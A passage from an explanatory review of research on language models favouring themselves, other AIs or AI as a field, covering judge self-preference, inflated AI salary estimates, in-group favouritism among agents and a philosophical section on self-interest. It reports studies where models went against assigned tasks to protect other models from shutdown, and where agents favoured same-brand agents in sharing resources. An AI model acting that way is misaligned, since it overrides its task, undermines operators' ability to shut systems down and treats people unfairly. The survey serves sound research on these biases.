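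The models' stated reasons changed along with their choices. With true labels, they chose GPT-4's Cockney version in 9 of 39 trials, and one model praised the deep commitment of Queneau's phonetic spelling. With the labels swapped, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39, and another model called Queneau's spelling "nearly incomprehensible". The models gave these reasons after choosing, so the reasons show how they defended their verdicts but not necessarily how they reached them. In the larger study, swapping the labels reversed the choice in about a third of 5,846 matched pairs of judgments.

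A weak preference can produce a shift of 34 percentage points because it can decide close comparisons. For example, a judge's underlying scores for two passages might differ by anything from −1 to +1 point, with every value equally likely, and a human label might be worth 0.34 points more than an AI label. The AI passage would then win 33% of comparisons under true labels and 67% under swapped ones. This is one reason the shift looks so much larger than the effects other researchers find with rating scales.

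The comparison with people also depends on the task. In *Know Your Author* (2026), 254 people each read a very short story with a human label, an AI label or no label. The labels had no reliable effect on how creative or enjoyable readers found the story, though readers assumed that a story with a human label had taken far longer to write.

For judgments of reasoning, the pattern was reversed, and the label "human" affected people's ratings more than models'. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people rate the logic of online comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice because it is traditional. People rated the faulty comments 3.35 out of 5 when the label named a human author, 2.53 when it named an AI and 2.40 when there was no label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, and their ratings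 did not differ significantly between any two of these conditions.

### Labels and style on the same texts

The most recent test allows a direct comparison of the effects of label and style. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Sergey Popov (2026), an economist at Cardiff University, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score pieces of writing out of ten, and changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Claude". He had written the first four pieces without AI.

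On those four pieces the effects were small and inconsistent. Compared with a human name or no name, an AI name lowered the average score by 0.09 points with GPT and 0.20 with Gemini, but raised it by 0.12 with Claude. None of the judges showed much preference for its own name over its rivals' on average, but the effects varied widely between pieces. When Claude was the judge, replacing a rival's name with its own lowered the score of a book extract by 0.56 points and raised that of an exam answer by 0.75. A test on a single document could therefore have found strong self-preference or its opposite.

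Popov then got a steadier result with 90 texts written by the three companies' models. All three judges scored texts with AI names 0.11 to 0.13 points below the same texts with human names. With a neutral filename, GPT scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than their general quality and its own strictness would predict. Gemini scored its family's texts 0.55 points higher than predicted, and Claude scored its family's texts 0.28 points lower. GPT and Gemini thus favored their own family's prose but marked down AI names, and the first effect was several times larger than the second.

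This makes it hard to explain GPT's preference in the blind condition by authorship alone. If GPT favoured its own model family's prose because it recognised the author as an AI, naming an AI as the author should also have made its verdicts more favourable.

### Partial to "me" but not to AI

These experiments suggest that models rate work higher when it is labeled "your own" or attributed to a human, and lower when it is attributed to "another language model". A judge loyal to AIs as a class would rate another model's work higher and favor the AI label over the human one. In most of these tests the labels had the opposite effect, and in the rest they had little effect or an inconsistent one. The preference for AI-written product descriptions (AI–AI bias) appeared when the models had no labels to read, so it probably comes from the prose rather than from loyalty to other AIs.

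None of these studies had the same judge rate the same text labeled as its own, another model's and a person's, so it remains unclear whether models rank themselves above people. Popov's results suggest that they may not. GPT and Claude scored their own families' texts only about 0.02 points higher under their own brand name than under a rival's, a much smaller difference than texts in general gained from a human name over an AI one.

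However, a brand name may not make clear to a model that the work is its own. The name helps a model's own work only if the model connects the name with itself, and GPT-4o did not do so until a prompt told it that it was ChatGPT. The phrase "your own selection" tells the model directly. This may be why that phrase moved scores by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale while brand names moved them so little, and why showing the names to the eight judges of medical answers did not increase their self-preference.

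Haverals and Martin think models learned to distrust the AI label because AI writing often appears alongside criticism in their training text, and because training on human ratings teaches them to treat human judgment as the standard. A similar explanation could cover the other labels. People usually speak well of themselves, and a model that has learned to link "me" with "good" would favour any name it took for its own, including Kingo's. If this is right, any attachment models have to themselves or to people comes from human writing.

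The account is plausible, and it fits with people showing the same tendency. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites further research in which both people and model judges put more trust in identical content when its label named a human author. But none of these experiments traced a label's effect to training data, and the fallacy study fits the account poorly, because people in it showed the bias and the models did not. Even a learned association is a bias if it changes the verdict on an unchanged text.

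Studies disagree partly because they word the author label differently. Replacing Queneau's name with "Human-authored" changed little, but labeling a text "your own" had a very different effect from labeling it with a brand name. How the judge receives the label can also matter. In a small check on one document, Popov found that Claude's name raised the document's score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename was part of the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when the model opened an uploaded file.

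The type of task probably explains more. When a model assigns "peace" to GPT or Gemini, there is no correct answer, so any association can determine its choice. Judging literary style also depends a good deal on taste, whereas a fallacy is a definite error that a careful reader can find.

But a definite standard protects a judge from the label's influence only if the judge applies it. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", and GPT-4's version of it used the letter nine times. The models, which are poor at checking individual letters, chose that version in 29% of trials when it was labeled as AI-written and in 64% when it was labeled as human-written. One model praised it for leaving out the letter throughout. Among people, 39% chose it with the AI label and 18% with the human label.

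## Favouring AI as a field in advice and estimates

Models often mark a text down when told that an AI wrote it, but they could still overrate AI as a field. Suppose a student shows a model two human-written prospectuses, one for a degree in AI and one for a degree in statistics, and asks what graduates earn. Graduates of both degrees earn $100,000, but the model estimates $110,000 for AI and $100,000 for statistics. The overestimate for AI is an example of pro-AI bias. Self-preference and AI–AI bias can't explain it, because no AI wrote or offered anything in this example.

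The main evidence comes from *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026). The October revision contains three experiments with 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Top-five lists

In the first experiment, each model answered 100 questions such as "What are the top 5 career paths right now?" No question offered AI as an option, though a few asked for software ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the 1,100 lists. Where it did, it usually came first, with an average rank of 1.23.

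| Subject of the question | Lists that included AI | Average rank when included |
|---|---|---|
| Startups | 99% | 1.02 |
| Study | 99% | 1.07 |
| Careers | 61% | 1.74 |
| Investments | 41% | 1.32 |

Trabelsi and colleagues call this "prominence" rather than bias because there is no correct list to compare the answers with. AI may well be among the five best things to study, and we can't call 99% too high without knowing the right figure.

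The method also makes a high count of AI answers more likely. Every question was about the present, with phrases like "right now" or "these days", which encourages fashionable answers. The count included any term that began with "AI", so a startup idea such as "AI-powered bookkeeping" would count as AI even though it is equally about bookkeeping.

### Salaries

Salaries can be checked against records. Trabelsi and colleagues used applications that American employers filed for H-1B visas, which let them hire skilled foreign workers. They matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs from the same year, state, industry, occupation code and official wage level. Each model saw the job's title, occupation, location and industry, and estimated the yearly salary. The error is

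(estimate − recorded wage) / recorded wage × 100

The models overestimated recorded wages by an average of 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the matched jobs, a difference of 7.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 8.8). The difference favoured AI jobs in all 11 models, ranging from 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Matched jobs can still differ in ways the records don't show, so the researchers also swapped titles. They took 495 pairs of one AI job and one other job, and asked the models to estimate the pay for each job under both titles, with all other details unchanged. The AI title raised the estimates by 10.2% on average, far more than was justified by recorded wages, which were only about 2.7% higher for the AI jobs. However, the swap changed the whole title, and "machine learning engineer" may suggest a more specialised job than "programmer"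 does, even to a reader with no views about AI.

The choice of benchmark is a more serious problem. The models estimated a salary, but the benchmark was the "prevailing wage", the going rate for an occupation in an area at a given skill level. Employers must pay at least this much and may pay more. The matched jobs had the same occupation code, state and wage level, so their prevailing wages could hardly differ much, even if employers paid their AI staff far better. Some of the 7.5 points may therefore be a real premium that the benchmark leaves out. The filings also record the pay that employers actually offer, which would be a fairer comparison.

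### Degrees awarded

The third experiment has a cleaner benchmark, since a university either awarded a degree or did not. The models estimated how many awards a programme had made in a given year between 2022 and 2024. They saw a description of the programme, the type and size of the institution, and the previous year's figure where one existed. Trabelsi and colleagues compared 304 yearly results for AI programmes with 304 for neighbouring subjects such as computer science and information technology. For an actual count y and an estimate ŷ, the error was

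log((1 + ŷ) / (1 + y))

where adding one keeps the ratio defined when a programme made no awards. After adjustment for the previous year's figure, the ratio inside the logarithm was 28% higher for AI programmes (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). For example, if the models guessed 11 awards for a computing programme that made nine, they would guess about 14 for a similar AI programme that also made nine.

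New programmes account for some of this excess. A university may open an AI degree years before its first students can graduate, and a model that doesn't allow for the delay will guess too high. Among programmes with a record from the previous year, the excess fell to 15%, and its interval only just excluded zero. About a third of the programme-years had no awards, and for those, guessing one instead of zero doubles the ratio.

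The excess also varied widely by year and by model. It was 54% in 2024, but only 18% in 2022 and 8% in 2023, and the two smaller figures were not statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 5 had an excess of 92%, compared with 7% for Qwen3.6-27B. Excluding the two most extreme models lowered the average from 28% to 19%. The direction of the error is fairly well established, since all 11 models shared it, but the average is a poor estimate of any one model's excess.

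### Experts and algorithms

A model that overrates AI might also trust machines too readily. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested this in two ways, first with eight models in mid-2024.

The eight models rated their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks, from diagnosing disease to recommending music. On average, each model trusted the human more, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale.

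The models then had to bet $100 on either the human or the algorithm, after seeing ten past predictions by each and the outcomes. One forecaster was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the human and the algorithm took the better role equally often, so a good judge would have bet on the algorithm half the time. For predictions of students' performance and criminals' reoffending, the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time. When the human had the better record, the smaller model from each family still bet on the algorithm in an estimated 68% of cases, and the larger one in 26%. The preference disappeared when both forecasters were called algorithms, so it came from the contrast between human and machine.

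In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both tests with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average trust ratings were nearly equal, although every model rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance. The models mostly bet in line with the track records, and their remaining bias towards the algorithm was borderline significant (p = 0.06). Over 18 months, stated trust had moved towards algorithms while the betting bias had shrunk, so it is hard to attribute any fixed attitude to language models in general.

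### Enthusiasm in the training text

Models may overrate AI because people do. Much writing about AI is promotional, and news stories about salaries report the extraordinary ones. A model that learned from such text would tend to overestimate AI salaries, whichever company trained it. This fits the finding that all 11 models tested, from nine companies, overestimated AI salaries more than other salaries.

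The amount of writing about AI is probably not enough to explain why models favour it. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), Khan, Amani and colleagues gave 12 models pairs of items with the same content but different named sources, such as two news outlets. The models with strong preferences largely agreed on which sources were better. The researchers then searched ten collections of training text for each outlet's name near the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not explain the rankings. For example, the BBC ranked high and Fox News ranked low, although Fox News appeared more often. Tapan Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers, and the favourite answer was the most common word in only 14 of 96 categories. Neither study compared AI with other fields, but both suggest that what people write about a thing matters more than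 how often they mention it.

An earlier version of the study by Trabelsi and colleagues compared how 12 open models internally represent the names of 14 academic fields with how they represent phrases such as "the leading academic discipline". On average, "Artificial Intelligence" was the closest match, but it was also the closest to negative phrases such as "the most disappointing academic discipline". The measure is crude, because some terms lie close to almost everything in a model's internal space. Still, the result suggests that AI may simply be the field models produce most readily, whether the question is flattering or not. If so, AI should also appear often when models list the five worst investments, which none of these experiments tested.

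This kind of prominence could explain the top-five lists. It explains the salary estimates less well, where the model is already given the job title.

### Estimates from the wrong year

Models could also have accurate figures for AI pay but apply them to the wrong year. If a model's estimate for 2023 reflects what AI jobs pay in 2026, it will look too high against the 2023 records. The prompts stated the year, but models may not have fully adjusted for it. Outdated knowledge is a less promising explanation, since in a growing field it should normally make estimates too low.

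The degree results give this explanation some support, because the excess was smaller among programmes with a past record. Comparing each estimate with later records as well could test it. If estimates for 2022 matched the figures for 2024, the estimates would be two years early, but if they exceeded every later figure, the models would be overrating the field.

### Choices by developers

Companies that sell AI would gain if their models favoured it. In an earlier version of their paper, Trabelsi and colleagues reported results that seemed consistent with that incentive. Four closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, overestimated AI salaries by 10.3 points more than other salaries, compared with 4.2 points for models with public weights. The researchers suggested that training might reward answers that present AI as a safe, modern choice.

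The gap between closed and open models disappeared in the revision, which used newer models and a different sample of jobs. The averages are now 7.0 points for closed models and 7.8 for open ones (6.0 without DeepSeek). Developers may still have influenced their models' answers, since open models also come from AI companies, but the main reason to suspect the developers that sell access is gone.

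Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, offers better evidence about commercial motives. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did. If Google had a general policy of promoting its products through its models, they should have recommended both more often.

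Developers can also shape a model's preferences without meaning to. Parikh measured how likely three open models were, at each stage of training, to choose the brand that most models recommend when the alternative was better known. The largest consistent change came when the models trained on pairs of answers, with one marked as better. The recommended brand's share rose by 11 to 24 points, although the pairs contained almost no brands. In one case, GPT-4o had rated the answers, and the trained model's choices moved about 8 points towards brands that GPT-4o recommends. Enthusiasm for AI could spread from one company's models to another's in the same way, but Parikh did not test that.

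### Favour for one's own kind

Models may favour AI because they are AI themselves. Telling GPT-4o that it was Gemini raised its ratings of products that ran on Gemini, but that experiment compared one AI brand with another, so it provides little evidence about how models treat AI as a whole.

Most of the evidence here suggests that self-preference is not the cause of pro-AI bias. When Bo and colleagues replaced "algorithm" with "LLM agent" in the trust ratings, the models of that period gave lower ratings, although a language model is much more similar to them than an unspecified algorithm is. The salary errors are also hard to explain as self-preference, because the people who hold AI jobs are human.

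A version of the title-swapping experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would add other fashionable fields, such as quantum computing and cybersecurity, and test the same model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) used ten such before-and-after pairs to isolate the training's effect on hiring decisions. If enthusiastic text is the cause, models should already inflate AI salaries before assistant training and treat other fashionable fields similarly. An effect that appears only after assistant training would implicate the developers' methods, deliberate or not. If the model favours its own kind, it should inflate salaries for AI alone, and do so more when the prompt tells it that it is an AI and less when the prompt gives it a human identity.

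A further check would be to include real salary survey figures in the prompt. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that shopping and search agents relied less on an item's source once they were given information they had lacked. If the salary figures also reduced the AI premium, the models were probably filling a gap in their knowledge with a stereotype. A premium that persisted despite the correct figures would be much harder to attribute to ignorance.

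## Whether AI agents favour other AIs over humans when sharing resources

A model that overestimates AI salaries may mislead a student choosing a degree, but one that allocates money, computing time or help could do more direct harm if it gave AI agents more than people with the same claim. Few experiments have tested how models divide resources between AI agents and people. More often, researchers use a method from social psychology, splitting AI agents into groups and measuring how the agents treat one another.

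In minimal-group experiments, which Henri Tajfel and colleagues made famous around 1970, researchers sort people into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two abstract painters they prefer. Each participant then divides points or money between two others, knowing only which group each belongs to. Participants gain nothing from the decision, but they still tend to give more to the member of their own group. Lee (2026) notes in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* that researchers have since repeated the result across cultures and ages.

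### When the other group is human

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a minimal-group experiment with 64 agents, all using OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini. In one condition, they split the agents at random into two equal groups. In the second, all 64 agents formed one group and learned that the other group was entirely human.

Each agent divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns in a payoff table. Column 7 treated the recipients equally. In lower-numbered columns, the member of the agent's own group gained and the other recipient lost. The three tables differed in the size of that loss. For every two points the group member gained, the other recipient lost roughly four in the "double-penalty" table, two in the "equal-penalty" table and one in the "half-penalty" table.

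| Payoff table | Column 1 (own group / other) | Column 4 | Column 7 | Average choice, other group AI | Average choice, other group human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 12 / −21 | 6 / −9 | 0 / 0 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal-penalty | 18 / 6 | 15 / 9 | 12 / 12 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half-penalty | 19 / −14 | 7 / −8 | −2 / −2 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both groups consisted of agents, the average choice clearly favoured the agent's own group on all three tables. On the equal-penalty table, it was close to giving 15 points to the agent's own group and 9 to the other. The favouritism disappeared when the other group was human, and the averages were about the same as when both recipients belonged to the same group (6.5 to 7.1). Wang and colleagues also swapped the rows of one table, and the agents' preference followed the group rather than the position.

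The double-penalty table gives the strongest evidence of favouritism, because favouring one side there lowers the total points. The total is −3 in column 4, compared with zero in column 7, the middle column. On the half-penalty table, favouritism raises the total from −4 in column 7 to 5 in column 1, so an agent that only aimed for a larger total would also have a reason to move away from the middle.

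When the researchers led agents to doubt that the humans were real, favouritism against them returned on all three tables. On two of the tables, the favouritism in the strongest cases was at least as large as between two AI groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn from human text and training both a habit of favouring their own group and a norm of treating humans fairly. In their view, the norm restrains the habit only while the model believes it is dealing with a human.

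In none of these conditions did the agents favour AIs over recipients they firmly believed were human. Agents that doubted a recipient was human presumably thought they were choosing between two simulated participants. That isn't the same as preferring AIs to people, though a real person could still lose out.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether AI agents favour other AIs, because the agents were playing boarding-school pupils. One agent's stated reason for an extreme choice was to reward a "classmate". Calling the other group human may have taken the agents out of that role, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether an equally striking label, such as "teachers" or "robots", would have the same effect. They tested only one model, which was already old.

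Two other studies compare how models treat AIs and humans, though neither tests sharing alone. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) used a trust game, in which one player sends money, the amount triples, and the other player decides how much to return. Most of the models sent more to a human than to an AI agent. The open model Vicuna-33B sent $0.40 more to a human, and $0.84 less to an AI agent, than to an unspecified partner. But a player may send more in order to get more back, so the result could reflect the models' predictions about what humans will return as much as a preference for benefiting them.

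*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) measured how much other participants influenced a model's answers, not how it shared resources. Twelve open models answered questions after seeing seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels, 17.4% when they were labelled as AI assistants and 11.8% when they were labelled as humans. Only the increase for AI assistants was statistically significant. The models kept their true identity as AIs, which makes the comparison more relevant than one between imaginary pupils. But a model may follow other AIs because it judges them likely to be right, and it gives up nothing by following them. When the models reasoned step by step, the average effect of sharing a group with the majority was no longer significant.

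### When giving has a cost

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, agents could favour their own group without giving anything up. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Yujiao Chen, 2026) tests whether that matters. It covers 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, with about 4,400 simulated societies and 3.3 million model calls.

A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log recorded what it gave and received. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions under controlled conditions, with or without the log and with the recipients' groups shown or hidden.

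Chen measured favouritism, F, as the points an agent gave to its own group's member minus the points it gave to the other recipient. Two comparisons then separate the effect of the label from the effect of past play:

- label effect = F(label, no history) − F(no label, no history)
- history effect = F(label, history) − F(label, no history)

Every decision came in two versions. In one, the agent had to give away all ten points, and in the other, it could keep some or all of them.

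| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.72 | 1.53 | −0.24 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

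With GPT-4.1 mini, the label alone produced a gap of 6.23 points when giving did not reduce the agent's own points, but only 1.84 when the agent could keep points for itself. The label effect fell by about two to seven points between these conditions for all 12 OpenAI models where it had exceeded three points in the first. The effect of history instead grew when agents could keep points, reaching about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. It was usually small when they could not, partly because agents already gave most of the points to their own group based on the label. History also affected how agents treated newcomers they had never played with, as long as the newcomers carried a group label.

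Chen infers that models act out their group membership when they have nothing to lose, and mostly stop when they would have to give something up. Consistent with this, deleting only the statement that the agent would receive nothing either way cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter.

Part of the drop occurs simply because an agent that keeps points has fewer to divide unequally, though. In the same test, agents with the option to keep points kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6 points. If there was no gap without the label, they split the remaining six points about 4.3 to 1.7, giving 72% to their own group, although Chen describes the split as almost even. In the version where agents could not keep points, GPT-4.1 mini's gap of 6.23 corresponds to about 81%. The label's effect on the percentage split therefore shrank less than its effect in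 points.

The history effect has a similar problem, because agents became more generous after ten rounds of play. Without a history, most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, and with one they kept at most 2.8. Suppose an agent first keeps eight points and gives two to its own group, then later gives all ten to its own group. The gap between what it gives its own group and the other group rises from two points to ten, even though the other group gets nothing both times.

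### Conformity or loyalty

Chen's strongest evidence comes from a further test that controlled what the agents had seen. Chen wrote ten rounds of history and gave them to the agents as their log, instead of letting a society develop. In the polarised history, each group favoured its own members. In the fair history, everyone split the points evenly, and in the reversed history, members of the agent's own group favoured the other group. A fourth history was polarised overall, but the recipient from the agent's own group had always been stingy to the agent, and the recipient from the other group had always been generous to it.

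The agents then divided points between two recipients, with the option of keeping some. Positive figures favour the agent's own group.

| Model | Polarised history | Fair history | Reversed history | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
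| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

The fair history removed all or most of the favouritism, leaving between zero and 1.6 points in every model. The reversed history made every model favour the other group. A change in generosity can change the size of a gap but not its direction, so the arithmetic problem does not explain this reversal.

An agent loyal to its group should keep favouring that group after learning that its members treat everyone alike, and it certainly should not start favouring the other group because its own members do. Chen therefore explains the favouritism as conformity, in which an agent copies the pattern of giving it has observed and uses the label to decide which strangers the pattern applies to.

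An agent that seems impartial may only be conforming to what other agents do. In live play, GPT-6 Astra divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but Astra agents began every game with an even split and so saw only even splits. When given a polarised history, Astra favoured its own group by 5.61 points. The effect was 4.96 points when it saw only others' past choices and 0.23 when it saw only its own. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also divided the points almost evenly in live play and followed whichever history it received.

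Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own, even when everyone else in the log showed it. Chen takes this as a sign that a model can have a built-in reluctance to favour its own group.

Repaying individuals might also explain most of these results. A member of the agent's own group who favours the other side gives the agent less, so an agent that repaid each recipient in kind would also reverse its preference under the reversed history. How a recipient had treated the agent clearly affected the stronger models' choices. Agents running on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider over the stingy insider, while those running on the four smallest favoured their own group.

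Repayment cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 mini favoured its own group by about five points even when the log contained only its own past allocations, which include no gifts to repay. Chen also moved agents to a new group and had them divide points between two strangers, one from the old group and one from the new. The agents owed neither stranger anything, yet on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models they favoured the one with the new group's label, which is hard to reconcile with loyalty to the old group.

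Some of the agents' behaviour looks loyal. When Chen offered agents a free move to another group, agents on eight of the 15 models never accepted, and agents on six others accepted at most 10% of the time. But they usually said they stayed because fellow members had returned their support. When members of their own group turned on them, agents on 14 of the 15 models nearly always paid to leave.

Conformity also predicts that, if agents follow the group, a public reprimand of the offenders by the other members should repair such a breach better than an apology from the offenders. This held on 14 models. With GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism towards the agent's own group 15 rounds later was 2.3 points if nobody had responded, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the offenders returned the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. Chen also expected that a member who shared a prize with the group would make agents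 more generous to the whole group, but on most models it changed only how they treated that member. Chen suggests that agents infer a norm from repeated behaviour and not from a single act.

The results are less robust for smaller models. Rewriting the instructions in plain prose reduced GPT-4.1 mini's history effect from 3.77 points to −0.10. Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for the nine models that showed the effect under every wording.

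The account also conflicts with some earlier interpretations. Lee ran simulations in which 20 agents complimented, helped or criticised one another over 500 turns. All six small open models in the study treated their own group better, but only when labels were visible. Lee sees this as similar to human in-group bias. But most of the actions required no sacrifice from the agent. The agents also built up a history as they played, so Lee's design, unlike Chen's, cannot separate the label's effect from that of past behaviour.

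Every group in Chen's societies consisted of AI agents, and the labels had no meaning outside the game, so the results don't show how a model would divide points between an AI and a person. If the conformity account applies there too, an agent should copy how it has seen other AIs share with people, whether they shared fairly or favoured AIs, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Favouring a named model

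A label that names a real model may influence models more than "Blue" or "Gold", as authorship labels do when models judge texts. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how five recent models treated other AI agents in realistic work settings, including some where helping another agent could delay the model's own work.

In a procurement task, Claude Opus 4.8 gave resources to another agent 51% of the time when the agent was GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude, but only 15% of the time when it was Claude labelled as GPT-5.5. The label had a significant effect, but the actual model did not. Claude seldom mentioned the other agent's identity when explaining its choices. It usually cited efficiency when it shared with an agent labelled Claude, and the need to focus on its own task when it refused an agent with another label.

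The label itself changed Claude's behaviour, so conformity doesn't obviously explain this result. None of the study's recipients were human, and the agent that lost out was also an AI, so the result doesn't show loyalty to AIs in general. Across the study's settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro also favoured its own family, but Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse than non-Grok models. Cassel and colleagues do not know what causes these preferences. A model might identify with its own name, or it might trust an agent that it expects to reason similarly.

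Even a selfish agent can have reason to cooperate if it expects the other agent to reason as it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. But if a player believes the other will make the same choice with probability p, it expects 3p points from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting, so cooperating looks better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

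In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that many models cooperate more with players similar to themselves. They gave nine models a score for how similar the other player was. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but never at 100%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly aimed to maximise their own points and rarely showed concern for the two players' combined welfare. A model may therefore cooperate with AIs like itself without caring what happens to them.

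Self-interest of this kind is a less natural explanation for the results of *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). All eight models in that study, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes went against their assigned task to protect another model from being shut down. They did so even for models they recognised as uncooperative, though more often for cooperative ones. The researchers consider solidarity among AIs as a possible explanation, but Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, also quotes their broader alternative, "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". If that is the cause, the models should protect a person facing a comparable harm at least as much.

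## Is this partiality a form of self-interest?

Self-interest is only one of several reasons people favour themselves or their own kind. It may not be why a model keeps another model running against its instructions, or why a judge model ranks its own medical answers first, though both behaviours look self-interested.

- Taste: a cookery judge grew up on sour food and gives sour dishes high marks. Most cooks who make them come from her own region, so her region keeps winning.
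- A mistaken belief about merit: a hospital director hires graduates of her own medical school because she believes they make fewer errors. The figures she relies on are wrong.
- Loyalty: a member of a grants committee votes for her brother's proposal, although she can see that another is better. She gains nothing by it.
- Self-interest: another member votes against the best proposal because its success would cost her the chance to run the institute.

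All four could produce the same list of winners, but they would respond differently if circumstances changed. If cooks from elsewhere started making sour food, the cookery judge would give them prizes too. The hospital director should change her mind when she sees the correct figures. The loyal sister would vote fairly in a year when her brother did not apply, and her ambitious colleague would vote fairly once the post was no longer open.

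Loyalty differs from self-interest, though the two are easy to confuse because a loyal person also does what she wants. In *Five Sermons* (2010, a modernised edition), the eighteenth-century English bishop Butler distinguishes self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from particular desires for things such as food, honour or a friend's welfare. A meal pleases us more than a stone would because we already want food, so the desire for food can't just be a desire for the pleasure. Someone who ruins himself to rescue a friend, or to destroy an enemy out of hatred, acts from a particular desire rather than from self-love.

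Doing what one most wants is not always self-interested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) gives the example of two soldiers, one who throws himself on a grenade to save others and one who pushes someone else onto it. Both do what they most want, so a definition that counts this as selfish misses the difference between them. Similarly, a model's verdict always reflects some tendency of the model, but that doesn't make the tendency self-interested.

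Loyalty refers to oneself in one way. Broad (1971) calls ordinary morality "self-referential altruism" because it recognises special obligations to one's own family or country. The sister on the grants committee helps this applicant because he is *her* brother, but she does it for his benefit.

Self-interest usually means the pursuit of what is good for oneself, and it is unclear whether anything is good for a language model. *Self-Love and the Vices of Self-Preference* (Adams, 1998) describes a broader kind of motive that doesn't depend on the answer. A person has a self-regarding motive when they want something that involves themselves and want it at least partly for its own sake. A man can pursue posthumous fame selfishly whether or not it does him any good, and a small child can be selfish about a teddy bear before she has any idea of her long-term good. In terms of behaviour, a model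 would have this kind of self-interest if it steered towards outcomes because they involved itself, used any available means to reach them, and gave up other things to get them.

### The argument

The case for saying that models have such an interest goes as follows.

1. A judge has a corrupting interest if something other than merit reliably bends its verdicts towards itself or its group.
2. Something other than merit does bend the verdicts of language models in this way.
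3. What bends them is identity, not style or quality.
4. The models pursue the favoured outcomes, even at some cost.
5. So language models have a non-monetary self-interest.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow. A man who ruins himself for a friend satisfies premises 3 and 4, because he cares who the other person is and accepts heavy losses to help him, but on Butler's account he does not act from self-love. To establish self-interest, premise 4 would have to be that the model pursues outcomes that favour itself, since pursuing outcomes that favour other models would be loyalty.

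A defender of the argument could settle for the weaker conclusion that a loyal model has a conflict of interest, which may be all that someone choosing an arbitrator needs to know. The ethicist Michael Davis, in *Commentary On Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board*, says that people who judge on behalf of others have a conflict of interest when a "special connection, commitment, or other interest" makes them less likely to judge correctly. That description covers both the loyal sister and her ambitious colleague, so it would also cover a loyal model.

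### Bias without an interest

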